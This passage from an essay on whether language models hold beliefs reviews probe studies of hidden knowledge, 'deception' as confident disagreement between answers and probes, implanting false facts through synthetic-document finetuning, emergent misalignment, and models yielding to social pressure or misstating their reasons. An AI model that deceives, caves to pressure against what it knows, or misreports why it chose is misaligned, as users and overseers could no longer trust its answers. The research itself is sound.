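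They called a disagreement "confabulation" when the model gave a wrong answer with high probability while the probe was unsure. They called it "deception" when the model and the probe confidently gave opposite answers and the probe was right. They used "heterogeneity" for disagreements that arise because the model does better on one group of questions and the probe on another.

Most disagreements were not of the "deception" kind. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, produced many of that kind, and it also produced many probe errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, and the researchers thought a better prompt might well have changed the result. On science exam questions, GPT-J got 84.1% right and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities got 90.5%. This suggests that the model's answers and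 the probe each carried some information the other lacked.

Confabulation gives little support to the in-between verdict, because an unsure probe doesn't indicate not-p and so doesn't conflict with the answer. The model may only be guessing. Heterogeneity is a pattern across a whole set of questions and leaves open what happens on any one of them. The cases that matter are those where the answer and the probe confidently disagree. Liu and colleagues add that even confident disagreement isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another, because human deception involves a view of what other people think. The in-between verdict doesn't require that choice, so it could still apply.

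### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define precisely what it means for a model to know more than it says. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and measure the model's knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it would generate the answer, or from a probe on its activations. The model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on the output.

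In one example, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. They compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, and ranking the answers by these probabilities puts the correct answer higher in only three pairs. The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was correct and measured the probability that it would reply "True". Ranking by that probability gets five pairs right, and ranking by the probe's scores gets all eight right.

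Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of this knowledge shows in behaviour. In every comparison, asking a model whether an answer was correct worked better than looking at how likely it was to generate that answer. So a model may accept an answer that it would hardly ever produce unaided, much as Schwitzgebel could at one stage recall his old phone number only with a prompt. He counts such cases as in-between belief, and that also seems right for a model that reliably recognises a fact but can't recall it.

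In the Volvo case, by contrast, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.98, so its acceptance of the right answer is not evidence of belief. Only the probe separates the two. It ranks "Volvo Buses" first but scores it just 0.465, so a cutoff of one half would reject it. Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% by sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one the probe ranked highest. But the disposition to pick better answers belongs to the model and the probe together. Without the probe, Gemma would still answer "BMW", and nothing in its behaviour on this question suggests that it half believes the answer is Volvo.

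### A model that always says YES

Villuri and colleagues chose logic problems because the right answers are certain. They made 600 short arguments by setting 30 patterns of proof in each of 20 subject areas. They showed each argument to a model twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion altered in a single respect, for example by inserting a "not" or by saying that the application, rather than the module, had passed its tests. The model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, said YES to all 1,200 questions.

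A probe trained on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested on the remaining one, with each pattern held out in turn, reached an AUC of 0.96. Some of that came from how plausible a conclusion sounds on its own, since a probe still reached 0.82 when the model never saw the premises. When the altered conclusion used the same words and only swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the activations carry information about whether the conclusion follows.

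To see how much of this reaches the model's output, the researchers used the margin between its scores for the two answers:

margin = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it says YES when the margin is above zero. The margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89), but all of them were above zero, so the model would say YES to every conclusion. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

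Suppose, as an invented example, that a valid conclusion has a margin of 4.0 and an invalid one a margin of 2.0. With the threshold at zero, the model answers YES to both. With the threshold at 2.93, the value the researchers fitted, it answers YES only to the valid one. In the experiments, this change raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on proof patterns not used to choose the threshold. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

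From these measurements, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes for a model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Regime | Probe | YES–NO margin | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Separates right from wrong | Also separates them, but lies on one side of the threshold | A new threshold, or a prompt that has the same effect |
| Concealment | Separates right from wrong | Does not | Only access to the activations |
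| Absence | Does not | Does not | Nothing |

The 0.6B model is mainly a case of miscalibration. Only the probe's advantage of 0.08 over the margin might count as concealment.

### Does a misplaced threshold excuse the answer?

Suppose the 0.6B model answers YES to an invalid conclusion with a margin of 2.0, which is low for that model. We could say that the model believes the conclusion doesn't follow, and treat the misplaced threshold as an excusing condition that masks this belief. Or we could count the threshold as part of the model's dispositional profile, just as the ranking is, and say that the model is divided.

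Both descriptions read too much into the model's YES answers. When the researchers negated the question, asking whether a conclusion failed to follow, every correct answer reversed, but the model still said YES most of the time. Someone who thought that a conclusion followed would have said NO. Of the model's 40 NO answers, 32 were to invalid conclusions, for which YES was now correct. So the model's YES is hardly an opinion about the conclusion. Juliet has considered views that conflict with her conduct, whereas the model has only a habit of agreeing and a weak tendency to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

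The case for excusing the models is that this habit is separate from their ability to rank conclusions. An examiner who took "pass" to mean "handed in on time" might pass every essay, yet nearly always pick the better of any two. We wouldn't doubt that she could recognise a bad essay. Villuri and colleagues found a similar separation when they gave the task to five models, each in 18 versions that varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options. Across the 90 combinations, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the margins were from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Changing the prompt moved the threshold, which affected accuracy much more than the quality of the ranking.

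Schwitzgebel also allows misunderstanding as an excuse, and one result looks like a clear example. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 in one version. That ranking is almost perfectly backwards, which takes as much information as getting it almost perfectly right, so the model had apparently swapped the letters. When asked to answer YES or NO instead, it got 93% right.

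The 0.6B model's excuse is weaker. The rough test in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is whether accepting an excuse would make the belief useless for prediction. For this model, the obstacle arises whenever someone asks the plain question. If we said that it believes an invalid conclusion doesn't follow, we would expect it to say NO, and we would be wrong every time. The base model already had a smaller version of the same offset before it was trained to follow instructions. A threshold fitted to one wording was also less accurate on others (63% to 83%), so no single correction shows what the model thinks for every wording.

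A misplaced threshold is therefore an excuse when it is the exception. Qwen3-4B believes that many of these conclusions don't follow, and one confusing set of labels doesn't change that. For the 0.6B model, the misplaced threshold is the normal condition, so it belongs in the model's profile. It isn't quite right to say that this model believes an invalid conclusion fails to follow, or that it has no such belief, because it can tell the difference when someone sets up the right conditions. This makes it a marginal in-between case. The judgement would be firmer if we knew whether the model would go on to use the invalid conclusion in a longer argument, just as Joe's going to the fridge after his guest leaves shows that he believes he has beer, though he stingily denied it.

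### What four worked examples show

Four worked examples in the prompt raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to 82%, almost exactly the same improvement as the new threshold gave. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, so the model now said YES about half the time. The AUC of the margins barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, and the questions stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

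The examples came from other patterns of proof, so they gave no hint about whether any particular conclusion followed. They were more like showing a person how to fill in a form than like helping someone remember a phone number, which often involves supplying part of the number. This is good evidence that the ability to tell many valid conclusions from invalid ones was there before the examples.

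If a model judges conclusions correctly after seeing examples, that is weaker evidence that it already had beliefs about them. A child who has never thought about whether 91 is prime might work it out after seeing a few similar problems, but she didn't already believe that 91 was composite. She was only in a position to form the belief. Unlike her, the model had ranked the conclusions even without the examples, which makes a prior belief more plausible. But a ranking alone doesn't make the model treat a conclusion as false, as someone who believed it false would.

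An answer that follows long reasoning may report a belief that the reasoning produced, so a correct answer after four examples is better evidence of what was already in the model. When the 0.6B model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it got 90% right, more than a new threshold could achieve, so the reasoning seems to have added something that the first margin didn't contain. Smolin and Wilder found a related effect when they had two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason several times about the same case and then state a probability. Roughly half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model happened to write.

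An average also doesn't show what happens on individual questions. With the new threshold, the 0.6B model still gets about 230 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and a badly placed threshold doesn't explain those errors. Qwen3-4B made 82 mistakes, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of them, or about 52. Random guessing would have been right on about 41, so those 52 are weaker evidence of divided answers than they may seem.

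### When a new threshold does not help

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a case closer to concealment. Ding and Zhang gave models short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They tested eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions. Probes recovered the answer that the story supported at least 97% of the time, but the models gave that answer 35% to 53% of the time because they tended to follow common sense instead.

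Platt scaling, which fits both a threshold and a slope to a model's scores, barely reduced the problem, but asking the question as a choice between two options solved it. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time on the plain question and 99% of the time when choosing between an arrow from cause to effect and the reversed arrow.

The information did appear in some kinds of answer. Whether a model counts as miscalibrated or as concealing depends on which question researchers use to measure its margin. On the dispositional account, the whole range of questions matters. If a model gave one answer to the plain question and the opposite answer to the forced choice, and neither format was especially unusual, it would have an in-between belief about what the story implies.

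But the two formats may be testing different things. A person who has just read a story in which smoking prevents cancer might say that smoking causes cancer because she takes the question to be about the real world, not because her beliefs are divided. The models may have done the same, since their accuracy was lowest on the version of the question that included the word "real". Researchers could check by adding "according to the story" to the plain question. If the wrong answers remained, the in-between verdict would be much easier to defend.

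Ding and Zhang also tested whether the models use the state that the probe detects. On stories that agreed with common sense, removing that state from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's responses to a causal question and to its reverse. Pushing the state towards the other answer had no reliable effect on what the model said. Replacing the model's whole activation at that layer with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. The detected state seems to help the model compare cause with effect without determining its answer, so a probe reading that contradicts the model's answer to one question is a poor guide to what the model will do next.

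Social pressure can produce a conflict that no fixed threshold explains. A model may state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then deny it once the user voices the opposite view. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traced this to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven models. Damping the strongest direction in that matrix reduced the behaviour by 31 to 77 percentage points. Social pressure is a familiar excuse for denying something one believes, and it fits this case better than that of a model that always says YES, because here the model answers the neutral question correctly. The excuse would be weaker if the model gave way to almost everyone who disagreed.

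### Conflicts that are only apparent

In the absence regime, the model has no belief for its answer to conflict with. Villuri and colleagues asked the 0.6B model to follow an ant that moved a few units left, right, up or down, and to say whether it ended up at a given point. The model again said YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to guessing, so the model plainly had no belief about where the ant was for its YES to express. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, so the model had worked out something about where the ant was.

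A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting which chains would end in a wrong answer. A high reading therefore can't show that the model disbelieves its final answer, because the reading is about as high when the model recovers from the error.

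The mix of test data can also exaggerate a conflict. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 400 descriptions of patients, of whom 144 needed urgent attention. The model caught 65 of these, or 45%, while a probe separated urgent cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but that subtracts a hit rate at one cutoff from a measure of ranking. Doctors wrote half of the descriptions for the study, and these included 132 of the 144 urgent cases. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the description would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also shifted the model's activations in the direction that marked the cases it had caught. The best setting corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and made 4 correct answers wrong.

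A conflict is more likely to be real on the Sydney question because it invites a common misconception. On such questions, a model's most natural answer is most likely to differ from other information it has stored. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which opens with the same false claim about Australia's capital, tested probes on 11 models. The probes did much better than signals from the output on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, but no better on standard questions. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another had an AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66, though training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. A low reading for Sydney deserves attention only if the probe also works on sets of questions it wasn't trained on.

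### Larger and newer models

Misplaced thresholds seem to be mainly a problem of weak models. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, the probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.01 at 8 billion. The 8B model had a different problem, with 113 of its 1,200 replies containing neither YES nor NO. When it had to choose one of the two words, it got 94% right.

Smolin and Wilder tested thresholds more directly by wording the same decision in three ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33%, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet on the disease pays two to one. These instructions are equivalent for anyone maximising the expected result. Weaker models changed their threshold with the wording and often required more confidence before betting. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study,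 came closest to the intended threshold and changed little with the wording.

Some kinds of conflict persist as models get larger. The gap Ding and Zhang measured was as wide at 72 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion, though all their models are well behind current ones. The best evidence on more capable models comes from behaviour alone, since outsiders can't inspect the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested those two and eleven other models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, in two wordings and two directions. For example, the model had to identify where the band Oasis played its first gig, and also which famous band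 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models also had more trouble producing the answer to a reversed question than recognising it in a multiple-choice test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems to appear only in the activations may be knowledge the model can use in some contexts but not in others.

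Responses that vary with how a question is asked are a more promising source of in-between cases than a misplaced threshold. A model might complete the paragraph about Oasis correctly and pick Oasis from a list, but name another band when asked about the Boardwalk. No single adjustment makes all these responses agree, and none of the situations is strange enough to excuse the wrong answer. It isn't quite right to say that the model believes Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but it would be misleading to say that it doesn't.

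## How far the rest of a model's behaviour is divided

A conflict over a single question can't establish that a model has an in-between belief, because that verdict depends on everything the model is disposed to say, infer and do. We also need to know whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, and whether the claim affects how it handles tasks that never mention it. Several teams have tested such dispositions together. Most begin by getting a model to assert something false, so that they know which later answers would show that it treats the claim as true.

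### Three ways of teaching a model falsehoods

Sturgeon and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to take on the outlook of 15 characters from the past. Ten are real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed. Darwin's include the claim that a luminiferous ether transmits light waves. The researchers also used a matching list of falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected, to check that training hadn't made the model more tolerant of falsehoods in general.

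In persona fine-tuning, the model trains on 300 questions answered in the character's voice. The questions are the same for every character, and some are general, such as "Who are you?" or whether people can truly change.

Character training takes longer. The researchers write a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and a second model answers questions in character. They train Llama to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, then train it on descriptions of itself written in character.

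In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful material in one narrow area becomes misaligned in other areas too. The researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice, and it began to give misaligned answers to about 6% of open-ended questions on other subjects. This model has no historical character to supply its false claims, so the researchers took them from 13 categories, ranging from Holocaust denial and praise for Hitler to plain errors, such as the claim that K2 is the tallest mountain.

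The researchers then ran three tests. The first measured the shift, which is how far training moved the false claims up a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They trained a new truth probe on each fine-tuned model to get this scale, since training can change how a model represents truth. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the ether, this could be whether light can cross a perfect vacuum.

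| Training | Probe shift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts are less comparable than they look in the table. The figure for character training is how much the falsehoods the character accepted rose relative to those it rejected, measured at layer 30. That figure is +0.20 at layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% and 82% cover all 13. The average shift over all 13 is only about +0.11. So the shift isn't clearly larger for emergent misalignment than for character training.

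### Performance, belief and something in between

The model with persona fine-tuning was playing a role. It answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when a user doubted them. It often did so in character, for example by giving up the ether while still speaking as Darwin. The model defended 65% of the claims that were both true and acceptable to the character, so it wasn't giving way to everyone who disagreed. It reasoned from a third of the false claims, which is no more than we would expect from an actor trying to stay in the part. Role-play accounts for what the model says about the ether, and we can say plainly that it doesn't believe in it.

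The emergently misaligned model comes closest to belief in its false claims about historical atrocities. It defends these claims and reasons from them, and their probe scores have moved toward true, though by only a little more than a quarter of the distance between typical false and typical true statements.

The rest of the misaligned model's behaviour fits belief less well. It stood by plain factual errors at high rates, although their probe scores had hardly changed. It defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% of the time against 35%), whereas before this training the model had defended truths more often. Someone who had only acquired some false beliefs would have no reason to become so ready to abandon true ones. A model that had learned to give bad information and stick to it would behave this way, and training on bad medical advice could plausibly teach that. Sturgeon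 and colleagues interpret the results as a change of worldview, which is more convincing for the claims about atrocities than for those about the height of K2.

The character-trained model is the best candidate for an in-between verdict. Under mild challenge it defended the ether 62% of the time, close to the 65% rate at which the similar persona model defended truths. It was 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny facts discovered after the character's time. Yet it failed to reason from the false claims in 30% of cases, and the probe scores for those claims moved only modestly. If the profile is what counts, the probe scores matter only as a hint that the model might behave differently elsewhere.

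The researchers tested character training with a system prompt that told the model who it was supposed to be, so an obvious next test is to remove that prompt. If the model then stops claiming the ether exists, role-play excuses its behaviour after all, but not if it still denies modern science while helping someone with homework. It would also be useful to ask the model to stop roleplaying, a request that worked on most of Gemini's assigned characters when Smith and colleagues tried it.

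The percentages also don't show how the model treats individual claims. The researchers sampled one reply to each challenge, so a rate of 62% might mean that the model half-believes every claim, or that it fully believes some and rejects others. Only the first would be widespread in-between belief. There is some evidence that claims differ, at least for the persona model, which defended about 7% of the claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. To find out whether the character-trained model is in between about the ether, a researcher would have to challenge it about the ether many times and in many ways.

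### Facts implanted by documents

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studies how deeply a model can come to believe a false fact. The paper defines belief depth as the extent to which the model uses the fact in related tasks, holds on to it under scrutiny, and represents it as it represents genuine knowledge.

The most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. The researchers described a world in which, for example, cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a model write textbooks, news articles and other documents from that world, and trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with ordinary web pages. The trained model used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The false fact could also affect estimates several steps away, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter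 ovens wear out sooner.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of the implanted facts. They told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the facts over four turns of conversation. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the models sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the facts were true. Giving the models more time to think made little difference. One model noted in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

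We can simply say that this model believes cakes bake best at 450°F, because it states this, acts on it, draws conclusions from it and defends it. The belief is false and artificial, but it is not an in-between belief.

The gravity model is different. The researchers trained it on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, when the true law is an inverse square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Both are ordinary tasks for a chatbot, so neither response is easy to excuse.

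The request for criticism doesn't explain the result on its own, even if it encourages a model to find fault, because the models with more plausible implanted facts usually failed to spot the falsehood in the same test. It isn't quite right to say that this model believes the inverse cube law, since it can identify the law as wrong, or that it doesn't, since it uses the law in calculations. The case resembles that of Ellen, who accepts a rule about Spanish nouns until she thinks of a counterexample.

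### Acceptance that gives way

A probe can also agree with a model's answer when the belief is shallow. Slocum and colleagues wrote the most convincing system prompts they could for each false fact. With these prompts, the model used the false facts in its work, and a standard truth probe scored most of them as true. But the model often abandoned the false facts when the researchers asked it to scrutinise them or had Claude argue against them. A researcher who looked only at the answers and the probe would have concluded that the model had a settled belief.

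The researchers also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, including many from documents, but not the most plausible ones. This is weak evidence of disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that instead.

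Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to deepen beliefs induced by prompting. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, hoping the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

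The model reasoned from most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models that had trained on thousands of documents about that fact. The researchers also checked which words its activations made more likely, and words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared. But when a user pushed back, it gave in more easily than the models trained on documents. A model's tendency to use a claim is separate from its tendency to hold on to it, and training can strengthen one much more than the other.

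Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised its scores further, but they warn that the scores also became harder to trust because the training closely resembled the test. A model could learn to stop mentioning where a claim came from without believing it any more deeply. The same caution applies to training a model until its answers, its reasoning and its probe readings agree.

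### When the training fails to change the model's mind

Some models assert a falsehood that their training never made them accept. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on false versions of 12 recent news events. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit it was false. The other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the false version was true. Every model trained on the first set asserted its falsehood afterwards, but they differed in how strongly a truth probe still favoured the real event.

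This difference predicted how the models behaved on unrelated subjects. The more strongly the probe still favoured the truth, the more often the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts. The models trained on stories were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts, and their probes mostly favoured the falsehood.

In a related experiment, a model trained on wrong solutions to mathematics problems made the same kind of error when it wrote its own solutions, but gave a higher probability to the right answer when it chose between options. The probe had also become worse at telling that kind of error from the truth. This looks like in-between belief in behaviour as well as in activations, since writing a solution and picking one from a list are both normal ways to answer a question. But the training used only written solutions,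 so the model may just have learned to write wrong ones without changing its view of the mathematics. More tests of how it uses the wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency itself causes the misalignment. Their evidence is a correlation across a small number of facts, and part of it has a simpler explanation. Models may learn dishonesty from answers written under an instruction to hide the truth, but not from answers based on a story. However, the correlation also held among the instructed models, which all had the same kind of training. If the researchers are right, a division over one fact can affect much more than the answers about that fact, so it would be a mistake to look for signs of the division only in tasks that depend on the fact.

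### Giving way under heavy pressure

Even a model's ordinary knowledge can look unstable under enough pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make 16 models abandon claims such as "2 + 2 = 4", "the Earth is round" and "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Eight of the models were available in October 2025 and eight in February 2026. The paper defines core beliefs as commitments on which so much else depends that we protect them even when we can't answer an argument against them.

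In each 20-turn conversation, the user tried a new tactic every turn. The user sometimes appealed to friendship and sometimes argued that a language model can't really know anything, but never offered evidence about the proposition itself. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, and every model did so at some point. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that friends should trust each other. Newer models mostly resisted this kind of appeal but eventually gave way to sceptical arguments about their knowledge.

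Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably protect these propositions, but they don't claim that the models lack core beliefs. Even that conclusion depends on a demanding standard. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs, so the results don't show how often models gave way. They also grouped suspending judgment with asserting a falsehood, although a philosophy student who admits under questioning that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 may still rely on it when she counts her change.

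The result matters less for ordinary belief than for core belief. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require a model's dispositions to be fairly stable unless it encounters new evidence. These conversations contained no relevant evidence, so a reversal counts against the model having the belief, but 20 turns of manipulation are very different from the situations in which we usually ask what someone believes.

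The result would matter more if the change spread to the rest of the model's behaviour. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, then said that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon. The researchers point out that people's beliefs also spread to their other claims in this way. But GPT-4o also compared the stars to lanterns hung from a great dome, which suggests that it was telling a story. A better test would be to ask it later in the same conversation to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it used the normal route, it would still have most of the dispositions of someone who believes that the Earth is round.

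### One number for sixteen answers

In the studies so far, researchers trained or pressed the models into conflict. Smolin and Wilder asked how coherent models are without such training or pressure. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

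For every case, the researchers used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, in words or as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number between 0 and 1, which they call z and interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

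log-odds of choosing yes = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a given prompt, a and b are fixed and only z varies from case to case. Together, a and b show where the model's threshold lies and how sharply the model applies it.

In an invented example, a prompt tells the model to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, and the fitted values are a = 4.39 and b = 2. For a patient with z = 0.2, the log-odds of z is −1.39, so the log-odds of screening is 4.39 + 2 × (−1.39) = 1.61, a probability of about 83%. For a patient with z = 0.05, the probability of screening is about 18%. If z really is the model's degree of belief, the same two values of z should also predict how the model bets on these patients and what probability it reports.

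The researchers worked out z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. The answer to a single direct question about the probability was almost as useful as all the other responses together, and gave more than 90% of the predictive performance for the best models. Weaker models were much less predictable.

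Smolin and Wilder also gave each case a second number, so that a model could have two separate tendencies towards the same question. This tests Schwitzgebel's claim that a person's match with a belief can vary along several dimensions. For example, a model might tend to call some patients healthy when asked directly but bet that they are ill, and call others ill but bet that they are healthy. One number would describe the model's view of these patients poorly, just as 0.6 does for Geraldine. A second number could record the difference between what the model reports and how it bets. In all 27 combinations of model and subject, the second number left the predictions almost unchanged.

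In these settings, a degree of belief is therefore a better description than an in-between state with many dimensions. This holds even for the weaker models, whose responses are harder to predict. If their inconsistencies had followed a stable pattern from case to case, a second number should have captured some of it. It did not help, which suggests that much of the inconsistency is noise rather than a sign of a divided mind.

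Smolin and Wilder also checked whether models' decisions reflect knowledge that is missing from z. The idea comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests for agents that "know more than they say". For example, a model might seem to give every patient in a group the same 20% chance of disease. If it recommends screening more often for those who turn out to be ill, its decisions contain information that the 20% leaves out. Smolin and Wilder found very little such information for the most capable models.

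### What the single number leaves out

Smolin and Wilder didn't look at activations, so we can't tell from their result whether a probe's output would have conflicted with the models' answers. This gap matters less on the dispositional account, but the study also covers a narrow range of what the models would do.

The models had no reason to mislead anyone. In the Werewolf cases, they had the perspective of a player who was not a werewolf and wanted to find out who was. A werewolf would know the answer and have a motive to hide it, so its public accusations might differ from its private votes. A single number would probably fit such a player's behaviour badly, even though its belief would be settled, because lying is an excusing condition.

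All 16 prompts also put the question openly and told the model to give its reasoning first. Similarly, Juliet would be consistent if she were interviewed 16 times in a seminar on race and intelligence, but the interviews wouldn't show how she marks essays. The gravity model looked like a believer when it solved physics problems and like a sceptic when it reviewed a text, a difference that physics problems alone would not have revealed. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovers many facts that models can't recall directly, so asking for reasoning first may remove some divisions before anyone can measure them.

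Finally, the researchers judged the second number by how much it improved predictions on average across all the cases. If a model were deeply divided about five patients in 500, that average would hardly change. The cases were also not common misconceptions like the one about Sydney, but questions whose honest answer is often "perhaps", which a degree of belief describes well.

The persona a model adopts also makes a difference. Sturgeon and colleagues assigned the models characters, while Smolin and Wilder didn't. In a blog post on what it would mean for models to have beliefs, Wilder leaves open whether clashing personas are several simulated agents, each with its own beliefs, or signs of incoherence in one underlying agent. If they are several agents, each could have a tidy degree of belief. The results would then fit together without any in-between belief, which would give the two-believers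 verdict an advantage over Schwitzgebel's.

### Reasons and choices

A model can also choose consistently but be wrong about why. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had eight model versions from four families choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four qualities, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also had to name the quality that mattered most to their choice.

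From 400 such problems for each subject, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to each quality. They used the weights to predict its choices in new problems and to work out which quality had contributed most. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1.0 and durability 0.4. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability, and drug B is one level better on safety. A scores 1.3 higher than B (1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0), so the model will probably choose A, mainly because of efficacy. If it chooses A but names durability as its main reason, its stated reason doesn't match how it chose.

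The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the quality a model named matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. That is modest, since a model would often be right by luck if it named at random any quality on which its chosen option was better. The match rate varied from 37% to 85% depending on the model and the subject.

Many of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. In the quarter of cases where they were most similar, the stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where one quality clearly stood out. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never gave symmetry as their reason, so they weren't naming qualities at random.

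In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, Freedman and Toni also tested which had more influence by removing one quality from the description and asking again. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the stated reason changed it 36% of the time. So the inferred reasons were usually the better guide to what the model would do, though the stated ones had some effect.

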